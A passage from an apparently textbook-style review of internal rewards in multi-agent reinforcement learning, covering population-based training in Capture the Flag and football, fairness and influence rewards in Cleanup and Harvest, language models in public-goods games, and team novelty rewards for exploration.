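Here π_w is the policy that an agent learns with weights w. The result of the match affects what the agents learn only through the outer loop, which adjusts the weights and the settings of the learning algorithm.

The designers still supplied a good deal of knowledge. They chose the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad. The starting weights had random sizes between 0.1 and 10, but their signs were fixed. Later changes raised or lowered a weight by 20%, which can't change its sign. The search could therefore adjust the size of the penalty for being tagged, but could not turn it into a reward.

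### Population-based training, step by step

To run both loops at once, Jaderberg and colleagues used population-based training, in which many agents learn side by side and the weaker ones copy the stronger ones. It worked as follows:

1. Thirty agents start with their own neural networks, event weights and learning settings, such as how fast they learn.
2. For each match, the system picks one agent at random and then three others, favouring those with similar strength. It divides the four into two teams at random and chooses a map.
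3. Each agent learns from its own experience of the match and its own private reward. The system runs 1,920 games in parallel to collect enough experience.
4. The result updates the agents' Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess. The difference between two teams' total ratings gives an estimate of how likely each is to win.
5. At intervals, the system compares an agent with another picked at random. It uses their ratings to estimate how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If one is sufficiently weaker, it copies the other's network, event weights and learning settings.
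6. Each copied weight or setting then has a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down, with a separate rule for one of the settings. No further change can follow for 1,000 games. This burn-in period gives the agent time to learn with its new weights.

Jaderberg and colleagues set the threshold for copying at 70%, but their wording is unclear. They write that the "losing agent" copies the better one if an agent's estimated chance of winning is less than 70%. Read literally, this would apply to an agent with a 60% chance, even though it is the stronger of the two. They may have meant that the better agent needed at least a 70% chance of winning before the other copied it.

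The ratings also deal with part of the credit-assignment problem. An agent with a strong teammate may win without contributing much, but its teammates change from match to match, so their influence tends to average out. However, adding the ratings assumes that a team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, which ignores pairs that play especially well or badly together. The comparison in step 5 relies heavily on this assumption because it predicts the results of teams of two copies of one agent, whereas every training match used four different members of the population.

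### What the evolved weights added

Jaderberg and colleagues trained simpler versions of their agents to find out which parts of the method mattered. One comparison used fetch, a game with the same flags and maps but no opponents. Two copies of an agent had to collect as many flags as possible on maps they had never seen.

| Training partners | Event weights | Network | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|---|
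| Copies of itself | Quake's standard points | Standard | 9 |
| Population of agents | Quake's standard points | Standard | 14 |
| Population of agents | Evolved | Standard | 23 |
| Population of agents | Evolved | Two time scales | 37 |

Quake's standard points give 6 for capturing a flag, 5 for a teammate's capture and smaller amounts for four other events. Replacing them with evolved weights raised the number of flags from 14 to 23. The final version also had a network that processed events at two speeds, which raised the number to 37 by helping the agents remember and act over longer periods. The evolved rewards therefore account for only part of the agents' success.

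Fetch leaves out attack and defence, so these gains may differ in size in the full game. The order of the results was similar there, with the best agents trained with Quake's points levelling off below strong human players and the complete agents finishing well above them.

The weights changed as the agents improved. Early in training, the agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. This weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled. Towards the end, the agents spent more time defending their own base, as one would expect from the larger penalty. They often followed a teammate midway through training, but later mostly stopped.

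### Playing with and against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in tournaments with and against the agents. The maps were new to everyone, and the players didn't know which teammates and opponents were human and weren't allowed to talk to one another. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. Humans beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. The agents had never trained with people, so their success in mixed teams is some evidence that their skills did not depend on familiar partners.

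The agents tagged opponents faster and more accurately than humans did, advantages that have nothing to do with teamwork. They attempted to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their attempts succeeded, compared with 48%. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them, the agents still won more often than humans did. A separate test of slower tagging is less conclusive, because the agents took 448 milliseconds to make a successful tag, while humans took 627 on average. Those agents won 85% of their games against scripted opponents.

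Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. They could talk freely and practise for hours. On one complex map that the agents had not trained on, the testers began to win consistently after six hours. They had charted the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own captures to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games, and 6.3% were draws. The agents coped well with new maps of a familiar type, but they could not adapt to opponents who studied their habits, because neither training loop was still running.

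### Rewards that fade in simulated football

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used population-based training for two-against-two football. Each of the 32 agents controlled a simulated body made of a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds. An agent could copy another if its estimated chance of beating that agent fell below 47%. It copied the other agent's entire network, but had only a 50% chance of copying each reward weight or learning setting. As in Capture the Flag, a burn-in period limited how often agents could copy each other.

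The private reward was a weighted sum of four signals: scoring a goal, conceding one, the player's speed towards the ball, and the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. Goals were rare early in training, so the two speed signals gave agents something to learn from. Agents with these signals began to beat a randomly moving opponent much earlier than agents without them.

Selection then quickly reduced the weight on running towards the ball relative to the other weights. The penalty for conceding a goal fell towards zero early but rose again near the end, so the agents first learned to score and later focused more on defence. In one version, each signal also had its own discount factor. The agents came to look further ahead when valuing goals and the ball's speed towards goal, and less far ahead when valuing their own speed towards the ball.

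At first both teammates chased the ball and crowded together. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance, although none of the four signals directly rewards a pass. Liu and colleagues also tested passing by placing two opponents in front of the player with the ball and a teammate to one side. In 100 trials for each side, an early version of one agent completed 0 passes to one side and 31 to the other, while a much later version completed 76 and 56.

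A reward for running at the ball helps a beginner that would otherwise hardly ever touch it. Once players can reach the ball easily, the same reward encourages both teammates to chase it, leaving nobody free to receive a pass. The reward is therefore a temporary aid, which fits the fall in its weight. But the bird searching for worms needed its novelty bonus for its whole life because its planner never improved, and some weights in Capture the Flag grew during training. An internal reward can fade if it compensates for inexperience rather than a lasting limitation, which requires the reward to stay.

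The football results don't prove that the changing weights caused the better teamwork, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare a version that kept the speed signals but fixed their weights. A weight can also drift without affecting performance, because agents copy it from a winner that was strong for other reasons. When Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment three times, the learning rate of the value-predicting network and the setting that encourages varied actions changed similarly each time. They suggest that less important settings would change less consistently.

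### How well selection keeps rewards in line with winning

Designers calculate a difference reward in a way that guarantees it matches the group objective, but evolved weights may not match it. For example, an agent with a large weight on tagging might chase opponents for the whole match while its teammate captures flags. The outer loop will tend to remove that weight, but only if the weight makes the agent lose to other members of the population on the kinds of maps they train on.

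Which football agents perform best can depend on their opponents. Liu and colleagues tested their agents against three separately trained teams, A, B and C. A avoided defeat against B in 59.7% of matches, B against C in 71.1%, and C against A in 65.3%, so no team was best in every pairing. The agents that rated highest in a tournament among those from the main experiments were not the best against these outside teams. Liu and colleagues concluded that their training population was less varied than the outside teams. If every member of a population plays in a similar way, selection can favour rewards that work against that style and fail against others.

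Selection also depends entirely on the external score that the designer provides. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) showed this with the video game Pong in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*. They assigned a reward of 0 or 1 to each of three ball positions (behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle), which gave eight possible reward functions. They then ran the same search for each of three goals: winning points, losing points and keeping the ball in play.

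- For winning, the selected reward paid only when the ball was behind the opponent's paddle.
- For losing, the selected reward paid nothing at all, since an agent that learns nothing loses anyway.
- For keeping the ball in play, the selected reward paid both when the ball was between the paddles and when it was behind the opponent's paddle. The more obvious reward, which paid only for time between the paddles, did not survive.

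The search over internal rewards would have produced losing agents just as readily if the external score had favored losing. In Capture the Flag, that score was hard to raise without playing well, because the opponents were also improving. Customer ratings or the number of tasks marked complete may be much easier to raise without doing what the designer intended, and a search based on such a score would then select internal rewards that encourage this.

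Another limitation is the amount of training required. The search for the agent with boxes of food required many simulated lifetimes for each candidate, which would be impractical for a game that takes hundreds of thousands of matches to learn. Population-based training avoids restarting from scratch, because an agent that copies another continues from a trained network. Even so, each Capture the Flag agent played about 450,000 five-minute games, which is more than four years of playing time, or over 120 years for all 30 agents.

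Continuing from a trained network also makes it harder to judge new reward weights, because most of what the agent knows comes from learning with the old ones. Selection may discard a reward that would lead to excellent play after 100,000 games if it makes the agent slightly worse over the first few thousand. Jaderberg and colleagues list this short-sightedness among their method's limitations, along with the difficulty of keeping the population varied.

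Both team experiments are several years old, and both searched only for numerical values for signals that people had already chosen. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, from 2010, describes a broader approach that evolves the program that calculates the reward. Large language models can also write such programs from a description of the task, which could replace many random changes with informed guesses. But a reward based on a plausible description of good teamwork may not teach agents to work that way. Researchers still have to train a team with each promising program and measure the team's external score, preferably against opponents not used in the selection.

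## Cleanup and Harvest: concern for others as an internal reward

Teammates in Capture the Flag won or lost together, but in a social dilemma one agent can gain at another's expense. An outer loop that selects agents for their own high scores may then select selfish ones. Researchers have tested several internal rewards to address this problem in two simulated games, Cleanup and Harvest. In both, an agent's external reward comes from the apples it picks, and the group objective is the total of all agents' external rewards.

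### Two ways to run out of apples

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) put five agents on a grid for 1,000 steps at a time. Each agent sees only the area around itself. An apple gives a reward of 1. Agents can also fire a beam, which subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the reward of any agent it hits.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some distance from a river. Waste builds up in the river and slows the apples' growth, which stops when waste covers 40% of the water. Every episode starts at that point, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans the river. The cleaner has to leave the field, and the new apples go to whoever is standing there.

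In Harvest, which has no river, an empty spot regrows an apple with a chance that depends on how many apples remain nearby. The chance is 5% per step with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. An apple therefore takes about 20 steps to regrow in a well-stocked area and about 200 beside a single apple, while a bare area stays bare until the episode ends.

Agents that learn only from their own apples do badly in both games. In Cleanup, cleaning earns no immediate reward, and most of the later benefit goes to others. In Harvest, an agent that spares the last apple in an area gives up a guaranteed reward, and any of the other four agents may take the apple a moment later. At a discount factor of 0.99, even an apple that is sure to arrive in 200 steps counts for only 0.13 as much as one picked now. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*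 (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), selfish agents ended up with a total of zero in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, where 400 is what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible.

The beam does not solve the problem for selfish agents either. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) found that such agents fined one another so often early in training that their returns were negative, and then learned to stop. In an earlier version of Harvest, the beam temporarily removed its target from play. According to *Gossip Agents* (2026), agents in that version eventually let the apples regrow, but by removing competitors rather than by picking less.

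Hughes and colleagues checked that both games are social dilemmas by fixing how many agents cooperated. In Harvest, they prevented cooperators from picking in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed defectors' ability to clean and gave cooperators a small reward for the group's results. Agents did better when all cooperated than when none did, but an individual could still gain by defecting. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that Cleanup is a social dilemma for groups of people too.

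### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues took their internal reward from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In its simplest form, the private reward of agent i in a group of N is:

U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the agent's external reward, and the sums run over all other agents j. The weight α sets the penalty for having less than others, and β sets the penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these penalties envy and guilt. Of the values they tried, α = 5 and β = 0.05 gave the best results.

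Suppose five agents in Harvest have recently earned 8, 6, 6, 4 and 0. The agent with 0 has been sparing the last apples in its area. If it is envious, with α = 5 and β = 0, the gaps between it and the others add up to 24, and its private reward is 0 − 5/4 × 24 = −30. It then fines the agent with 8, which takes 1 from its own earnings and 50 from the target's, leaving the target at −42. The remaining gaps are 7, 7 and 5, so the envious agent's private reward becomes −1 − 5/4 × 19 = −24.75. It has gained 5.25 from a fine that would have left a selfish agent 1 worse off. Envy therefore makes it worthwhile to punish agents that take too much.

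For a guilty agent with 8, using β = 0.05 and α = 0, the gaps add up to 16 and the penalty is only 0.2. In a single comparison, one more apple would add 1 to its reward and 0.05 to its penalty. But rewards in the games arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade a little at every step. The extra penalty therefore recurs at each step until the apple has faded from the agent's total. If the agent stays ahead of all the others and its total keeps 97.5% of its value per step, the rate that Wang and colleagues used, the extra penalties add up to 0.05 × 40 = 2. After discounting, they come to about 1.4, which is still more than the apple's reward of 1.

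Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward rose well above that of selfish agents. A guilty agent that is ahead can shrink the gap quickly by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. Envy did not help, because fining an agent for eating does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly. Selfish learners all begin by picking apples as fast as they can, so nobody is far ahead and there is little to feel guilty about. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent among five was enough. That agent's fines taught the others not to overpick. But the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines, so the number of apples eaten rose much more than the total reward.

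Both penalties arrive while an agent is overpicking or neglecting the river, hundreds of steps before the apples run out. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the internal reward, its benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that inequity aversion works partly by making a distant loss easier to learn from, and not only by making agents value equality.

### Social value orientation in uniform and mixed groups

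Inequity aversion always favours equal rewards, whereas social value orientation lets the designer aim for other divisions. McKee and colleagues used this private reward:

U_i = r_i − w · |θ_target − θ_i|, with θ_i = arctan(average reward of the others / r_i)

The weight w sets the strength of the internal reward. If the others average three apples for every one the agent gets, its angle θ_i is about 72°.

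McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. All the agents in a uniform population had the same target angle, while the targets in a mixed population varied around an average, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. The table gives the average total reward and an equality score, which is 0 if one agent gets everything and 1 if all get the same.

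| Target angles | HarvestPatch: total | Equality | Cleanup: total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists had the highest total reward in HarvestPatch, but a few agents received most of it. Each altruist's internal reward favoured having less than the others, which five agents cannot all do at once. Most settled into producing or sparing apples, while a few specialised in eating them, against their own internal reward. The mixed groups with an average of 75° shared rewards much more evenly, and in Cleanup they also earned more than three times as much as the altruists.

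These groups may have done so poorly in Cleanup because equal rewards meet a 45° target no matter how small they are. The choice of w may also have hurt them, because McKee and colleagues picked the values that worked best for altruists.

The experiment gives only limited evidence that mixing itself helped. McKee and colleagues tested only one average angle, 45°, in both uniform and mixed populations, and mixing made little difference to the totals there. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so the success in Cleanup may be due to a better angle rather than variety. Among the mixed populations, more variety was linked to a higher median reward in HarvestPatch when the average angle was also high. The corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

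The target angles affected behaviour in the intended direction. McKee and colleagues closely examined one successful mixed population in each game. Agents with higher target angles cleaned more, spared more of the last apples in a patch and kept further away from one another. In Cleanup, they also tended to leave for the river while they could still see apples. Overall, though, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their target angles specified.

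### Influence on what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing one another's actions. The private reward of agent k is α times its external reward plus β times its influence c_k, where:

c_k = Σ KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

The sum is over the other agents j, and s_j is the situation that j observes. The reward compares the estimated probabilities of j's actions given what k did with those probabilities averaged over the actions k could have taken. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero if they are the same.

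For example, suppose k can move or stay, and does each half of the time. Its neighbour heads for the field with a probability of 90% if k moves and 10% if k stays. The calculation has three steps:

1. k moves, so the neighbour's chance of heading for the field is 90%.
2. k works out what the neighbour would have done if k had stayed, and averages over both of its own possible actions. The result is 50%.
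3. k compares the two distributions. Its influence reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

If the neighbour headed for the field half of the time whatever k did, the reward would be zero.

In the basic version, the influencers acted first and had direct access to the other agents' policies. In a second version, agents could send symbols to one another and received influence rewards for messages that changed what the listeners did. In a third, each agent trained its own network to predict the others' actions and used those predictions to calculate its influence. The agent received the influence reward only for agents it could see, because its predictions about the rest were less reliable.

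Jaques and colleagues first tested the influence reward in a small environment where one agent was trapped in a box and another could either let it out or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. In Cleanup, one influencer learned to move only when going after an apple, so agents that could not see the field could tell from its movement that apples had grown. The total rewards are listed below, with the inequity-aversion scores from Hughes and colleagues.

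| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learning | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of influence beat selfish learning, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The scores come from the best settings the researchers found. For Harvest, they left out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, since such groups score well by accident because they have one fewer competitor.

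### Evolving altruism instead of designing it

Wang and colleagues evolved the internal reward using population-based training, as in Capture the Flag, with 50 agents. A very small neural network, the reward network, calculated an internal reward from the recent rewards of all five players. This was added to the reward an agent got from its own apples. A separate policy network chose the agent's actions and learned from the combined reward.

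In the simplest design, each agent had its own reward network, and selection favoured agents whose own external returns were high. When the players for each episode were drawn at random from the population, this design did not improve performance in Cleanup and improved it only moderately in Harvest.

Suppose an altruist gives up 4 apples to clean, and its cleaning produces 10 apples that the five players share equally. The group gains 6 apples, but the altruist gets back only 2 and ends up 2 worse off. A selfish player in the same group gets the same share without giving up any apples. When groups are formed at random, altruists and selfish agents benefit equally often from other altruists, so the altruists score lower on average. Selection then replaces their reward networks with selfish ones, even though five altruists together would earn 6 apples each and five selfish agents would earn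 none.

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to group agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that altruists mostly played with each other. In the example, the altruists would then earn 6 each and spread. Grouping worked very well in both games for agents with reward networks, but made no difference for agents without them. It also requires a reliable measure of cooperativeness. In Cleanup the researchers counted how often each agent cleaned, but in many settings nobody has such a measure, or agents could fake it.

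The other remedy was to give all five players the same reward network for an episode. Selection of each policy network still depended on its own player's return, but selection of the reward network depended on the group's total return. In the example, an altruistic reward network scores 30 and a selfish one scores 0. A selfish reward network can no longer benefit from altruistic ones in its group, because all the players share one network. Even with random groups, this matched the results of both grouping similar agents and inequity aversion.

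The comparison changes both whether players share a reward network and which score selection uses. Sharing probably matters more, because when all five players have the same reward network, the group's total return is five times the average player's return, so either score would rank the networks in the same order.

Different networks evolved for the two games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The Harvest network combined two signals with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues suggest may have helped prevent overpicking. A designer who gave agents the same social preference for both games might therefore do well in only one.

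### Exploitation, hidden rewards and harmful influence

Agents that care about others are easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents kept up cooperation only when the whole group was guilty. A selfish newcomer could stay in the field while the others cleaned. Envious agents are harder to exploit because they punish, and one was enough to sustain cooperation in Harvest, but their fines take away a lot of reward. Exploitation is a serious problem on an open network, where a designer controls only some of the agents, and less of a problem when one designer trains every agent and nobody else can join.

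Inequity aversion and Wang's reward networks, like social value orientation, require agents to know what the others have earned. A robot from one company may have no access to the rewards of another company's robot. The influence reward doesn't require this, but agents need a good model of how others will react, and errors in that model become errors in the reward.

Jaques and colleagues accept that influence can hinder others as well as help them, but argue that this matters less if agents earn influence only through messages. Listeners in that version learned only from their own external reward, so they had no reason to keep responding to messages that didn't help them. Across 100 training runs with different settings, agents that responded more to messages earned more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But this protection depends on repeated contact, because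 a listener that meets a liar only once has no chance to learn to ignore it.

### Payments and contracts

A designer can also leave the agents selfish and change the external payoffs. In the cleaning example, the cleaner loses 2 and each of the other four players gains 2. If each of the four pays the cleaner 1, the cleaner ends up with 2 and the others with 1 each. All five now prefer this to a dirty river, so none needs an internal reward for helping. A contract would fix the payments in advance and make them binding.

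Payments suit groups whose members belong to different owners, because nobody has to change how another owner's agent learns. But someone has to check who cleaned and make the others pay. Without enforcement, each player would rather let the other three pay, which creates a new social dilemma. An internal reward needs no enforcement, but it works only in agents whose training the designer controls.

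Payments also waste less reward than fines. A payment moves reward from one agent to another and leaves the total unchanged, whereas each successful use of the beam in Cleanup or Harvest reduces the total by 51. A fine can still be worthwhile if the threat changes behaviour and agents rarely have to carry it out.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents reward or punish each other in a public-goods game. An agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or to take three away. People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. All nine models or model settings rewarded more often than they punished, and GPT-4o never punished.

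### Do reasoning models contribute less?

In the same game, seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds without talking. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among its members. If all seven were in one pool, each token returned 0.23 to the agent that contributed it. An agent therefore earned the most by keeping everything, though everyone did better if all contributed.

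The four models without special training in step-by-step reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed the least and often explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. However, the two groups of models may differ in much besides reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, rising from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 11.1 and 12.6 at higher settings, although the 12.6 comes from a single run.

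In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) made a closer comparison by testing reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same companies. Four players each chose once whether to contribute, and the experimenters doubled the contributions and split them equally among all four. The numbers below are contributions in 100 trials.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
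|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning greatly reduced contributions in the OpenAI and Google models but hardly changed Claude's. Differences in training do not fully explain the result for GPT-4o, because the same model contributed in 33% of trials instead of 96% when Li and Shirado had it work through 15 steps before deciding.

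A selfish player does best by keeping the money in a game played only once, so the reasoning models may have worked this out. In groups that played ten rounds, the same behaviour lowered earnings. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding, but GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on.

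These models are now old, and newer results do not settle whether reasoning still has this effect. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Five copies of a model played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. The copies could not communicate, but they kept notes from one trial to the next. They had to discover hidden rules, such as which pairs of tools removed which kind of waste.

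The models usually improved once they had learned some of the rules, but cooperation did not last. In Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents cleaned. In Harvest, every team eventually used up the apples, and only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did clearly better than a simple program that ate apples as soon as it could. Even the strongest model, which described the dilemma in its notes, either emptied the orchard or let others exploit it. When different models played together, one cooperative agent kept the river clean in Cleanup but lowered its own score by doing so. In Harvest, no single agent could save the apples.

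Guo and colleagues did not compare the same models with and without reasoning, and they used only three sets of hidden rules per game. Some of the failures may also have happened because the rules were hard to discover, not because the models were selfish. But the results show that models can understand a social dilemma and still fail to solve it.

### Whether a model's disposition acts like a social reward

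An internal reward for helping others may seem to explain why a language model contributes without being told to, but such a reward would lead to fairly specific behaviour. In the game with seven players, an agent loses 0.77 for each token it contributes, and the other six gain 1.37 in total. An agent that adds a fixed share of the others' gains to its own should contribute everything if that share is above 0.56, and nothing if it is below. Many models contributed something in between, and o3-mini often gave about half its tokens round after round, whatever happened. Inequity aversion could explain some of this, since an agent may want to match the others, but so could a habit of choosing the middle.

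*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested three models in a ten-round public-goods game and reports that cooperation began at roughly 40–60% and then fell, often faster when the instructions were in Vietnamese than in English. The payoffs were the same in both languages, so a fixed concern for the other players' rewards would not explain the difference.

Models also respond to experience differently from people, whose contributions usually decline over repeated rounds. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. Dispositions in these experiments therefore act more like policies learned in training than like a social reward. In Cleanup, a guilt penalty keeps teaching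 an agent to clean, whereas a deployed model receives no such signal. A few extra steps of reasoning can also change the model's choice.

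## Searching together: novelty rewards in teams with a rare external reward

Agents that share one score have no reason to exploit each other, but they may never earn it. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) simulated rovers that have to observe a distant site. The team scores only if enough rovers are in range at the same moment, and it learns the score after 50 steps. Suppose a site needs five rovers, and each one is independently in range 5% of the time. At least one rover is in range in about 23% of steps, but all five are in range in only about one step in 3.2 million, and until that happens every policy scores zero.

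A novelty reward gives the agents something to learn from before they find the external reward. It also makes them explore more of the environment, which raises their chance of finding the external reward. But a novelty reward that works for a single agent can lead a team to waste most of its effort.

### Visit counts and prediction errors

The simplest novelty reward counts visits. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula:

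f = 1 / N^0.7

Here N is the number of times the agent has visited its current cell. The first visit is worth 1, the tenth 0.20 and the hundredth 0.04.

Counting works only if the agent can recognise places it has been before, which is difficult when it sees the world through a camera and no two images are identical. Prediction error, the curiosity reward described earlier, avoids counting but attracts agents to random events. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser, 2022) reviews several remedies, including random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output for each observation. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. The agent no longer has to predict what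 happens next, so a random event doesn't keep the error high merely by being unpredictable.

Both rewards normally depend on one agent's own history. Suppose four robots search a building with 40 rooms for missing people. A room that one robot has searched is still new to the other three, so each robot gets a bonus for each of the 40 rooms, and together they make 160 visits when 40 would have been enough.

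Treating the team as one large agent doesn't solve this well. The designer could count how often the agents have occupied each combination of positions, but two agents on 100 cells have 10,000 combinations and four agents have 100 million. Iqbal and Sha tried this kind of count with two agents, and it led to less efficient learning than their own method.

### Five novelty rewards for a team

Iqbal and Sha let each agent's reward depend on how novel its observation is to everyone in the team. They compared five versions:

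- Independent: the agent receives its own novelty value and ignores the others.
- Minimum: the agent receives the lowest novelty value that any team member has for the place.
- Covering: the agent receives its own novelty value, but only where the place is more novel to it than to the average team member.
- Burrowing: the agent receives its own novelty value, but only where the place is less novel to it than to the average team member.
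- Leader-follower: one agent receives the burrowing reward and the rest receive the covering reward.

If agent A has visited a cell ten times and agent B has visited it once, the cell's novelty is 0.20 for A and 1 for B, an average of 0.60.

| Reward | B receives | A receives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Covering | 1 | 0 |
| Burrowing | 0 | 0.20 |
| Leader-follower, A leading | 1 | 0.20 |
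| Leader-follower, B leading | 0 | 0 |

The minimum reward sends B elsewhere, because a cell that neither agent knows well is worth up to five times as much. Burrowing also keeps B away from A's territory. An agent that enters new ground immediately knows it better than its teammates do, so it keeps earning the reward there until it reaches a dead end. Covering instead sends B where A has already been, because B earns nothing for ground that only B has seen.

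Iqbal and Sha wanted their rewards to follow two rules. An agent's reward should never rise because a place has become more familiar to any agent, and it should approach zero as the place becomes familiar to the agent itself. Covering breaks the first rule when the average novelty falls below an agent's own. If A and B have each visited a cell once, B's covering reward is zero. If A then visits the cell again, B's reward jumps to 1.

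### Choosing a reward during training

A designer usually can't know in advance which of these rewards suits a task. Iqbal and Sha therefore trained five sets of policies at once, one for each reward, and added a selector that chooses one set at the start of each episode. The selector keeps a number φ_j for each set j and chooses that set with probability proportional to exp(φ_j). It raises φ_j after an episode in which set j earns a high external return. A bonus for varied choices prevents the selector from settling on one set too early.

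The selector acts as an outer loop, since it learns only from the external score, but it chooses among five fixed rewards and doesn't alter them. All five sets of policies learn from the same stored experience, so if the burrowing policies find a treasure, the other four sets can learn from it. The whole method therefore uses no more experience than a training run with one reward.

Within each set, the agents learned from the external reward plus β times the novelty reward, with β = 0.1.

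### Treasure hunts on a grid and in a 3D maze

Iqbal and Sha tested the rewards with three treasure hunts. In the first, the team had to collect every treasure on the map, so it helped to spread out. In the second, all agents had to collect the same treasure. In the third, each agent had to collect its own. The agents shared all external rewards. They received a small penalty at every step and a positive reward only when one of them picked up a treasure that the task allowed.

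The grid also contained holes that opened at random and sent agents back to the start. The 3D version used VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom, where agents saw the maze through small greyscale images. The table gives the average number of treasures that two agents collected, out of a possible two.

| Task | Independent | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing | Leader-follower | Selector |
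|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: collect all | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| Grid: same treasure | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| Grid: own treasure | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| VizDoom: collect all | 0.94 | 1.57 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 0.61 | 1.98 |
| VizDoom: same treasure | 1.52 | 1.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| VizDoom: own treasure | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.64 |

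Burrowing was the best fixed reward when agents had to collect all the treasure, as expected for a task that requires separate territories. It did poorly when they had to meet at the same treasure. Independent novelty did very well at that task on the grid, but partly because the holes opened less often than in the first task, which made exploring easier.

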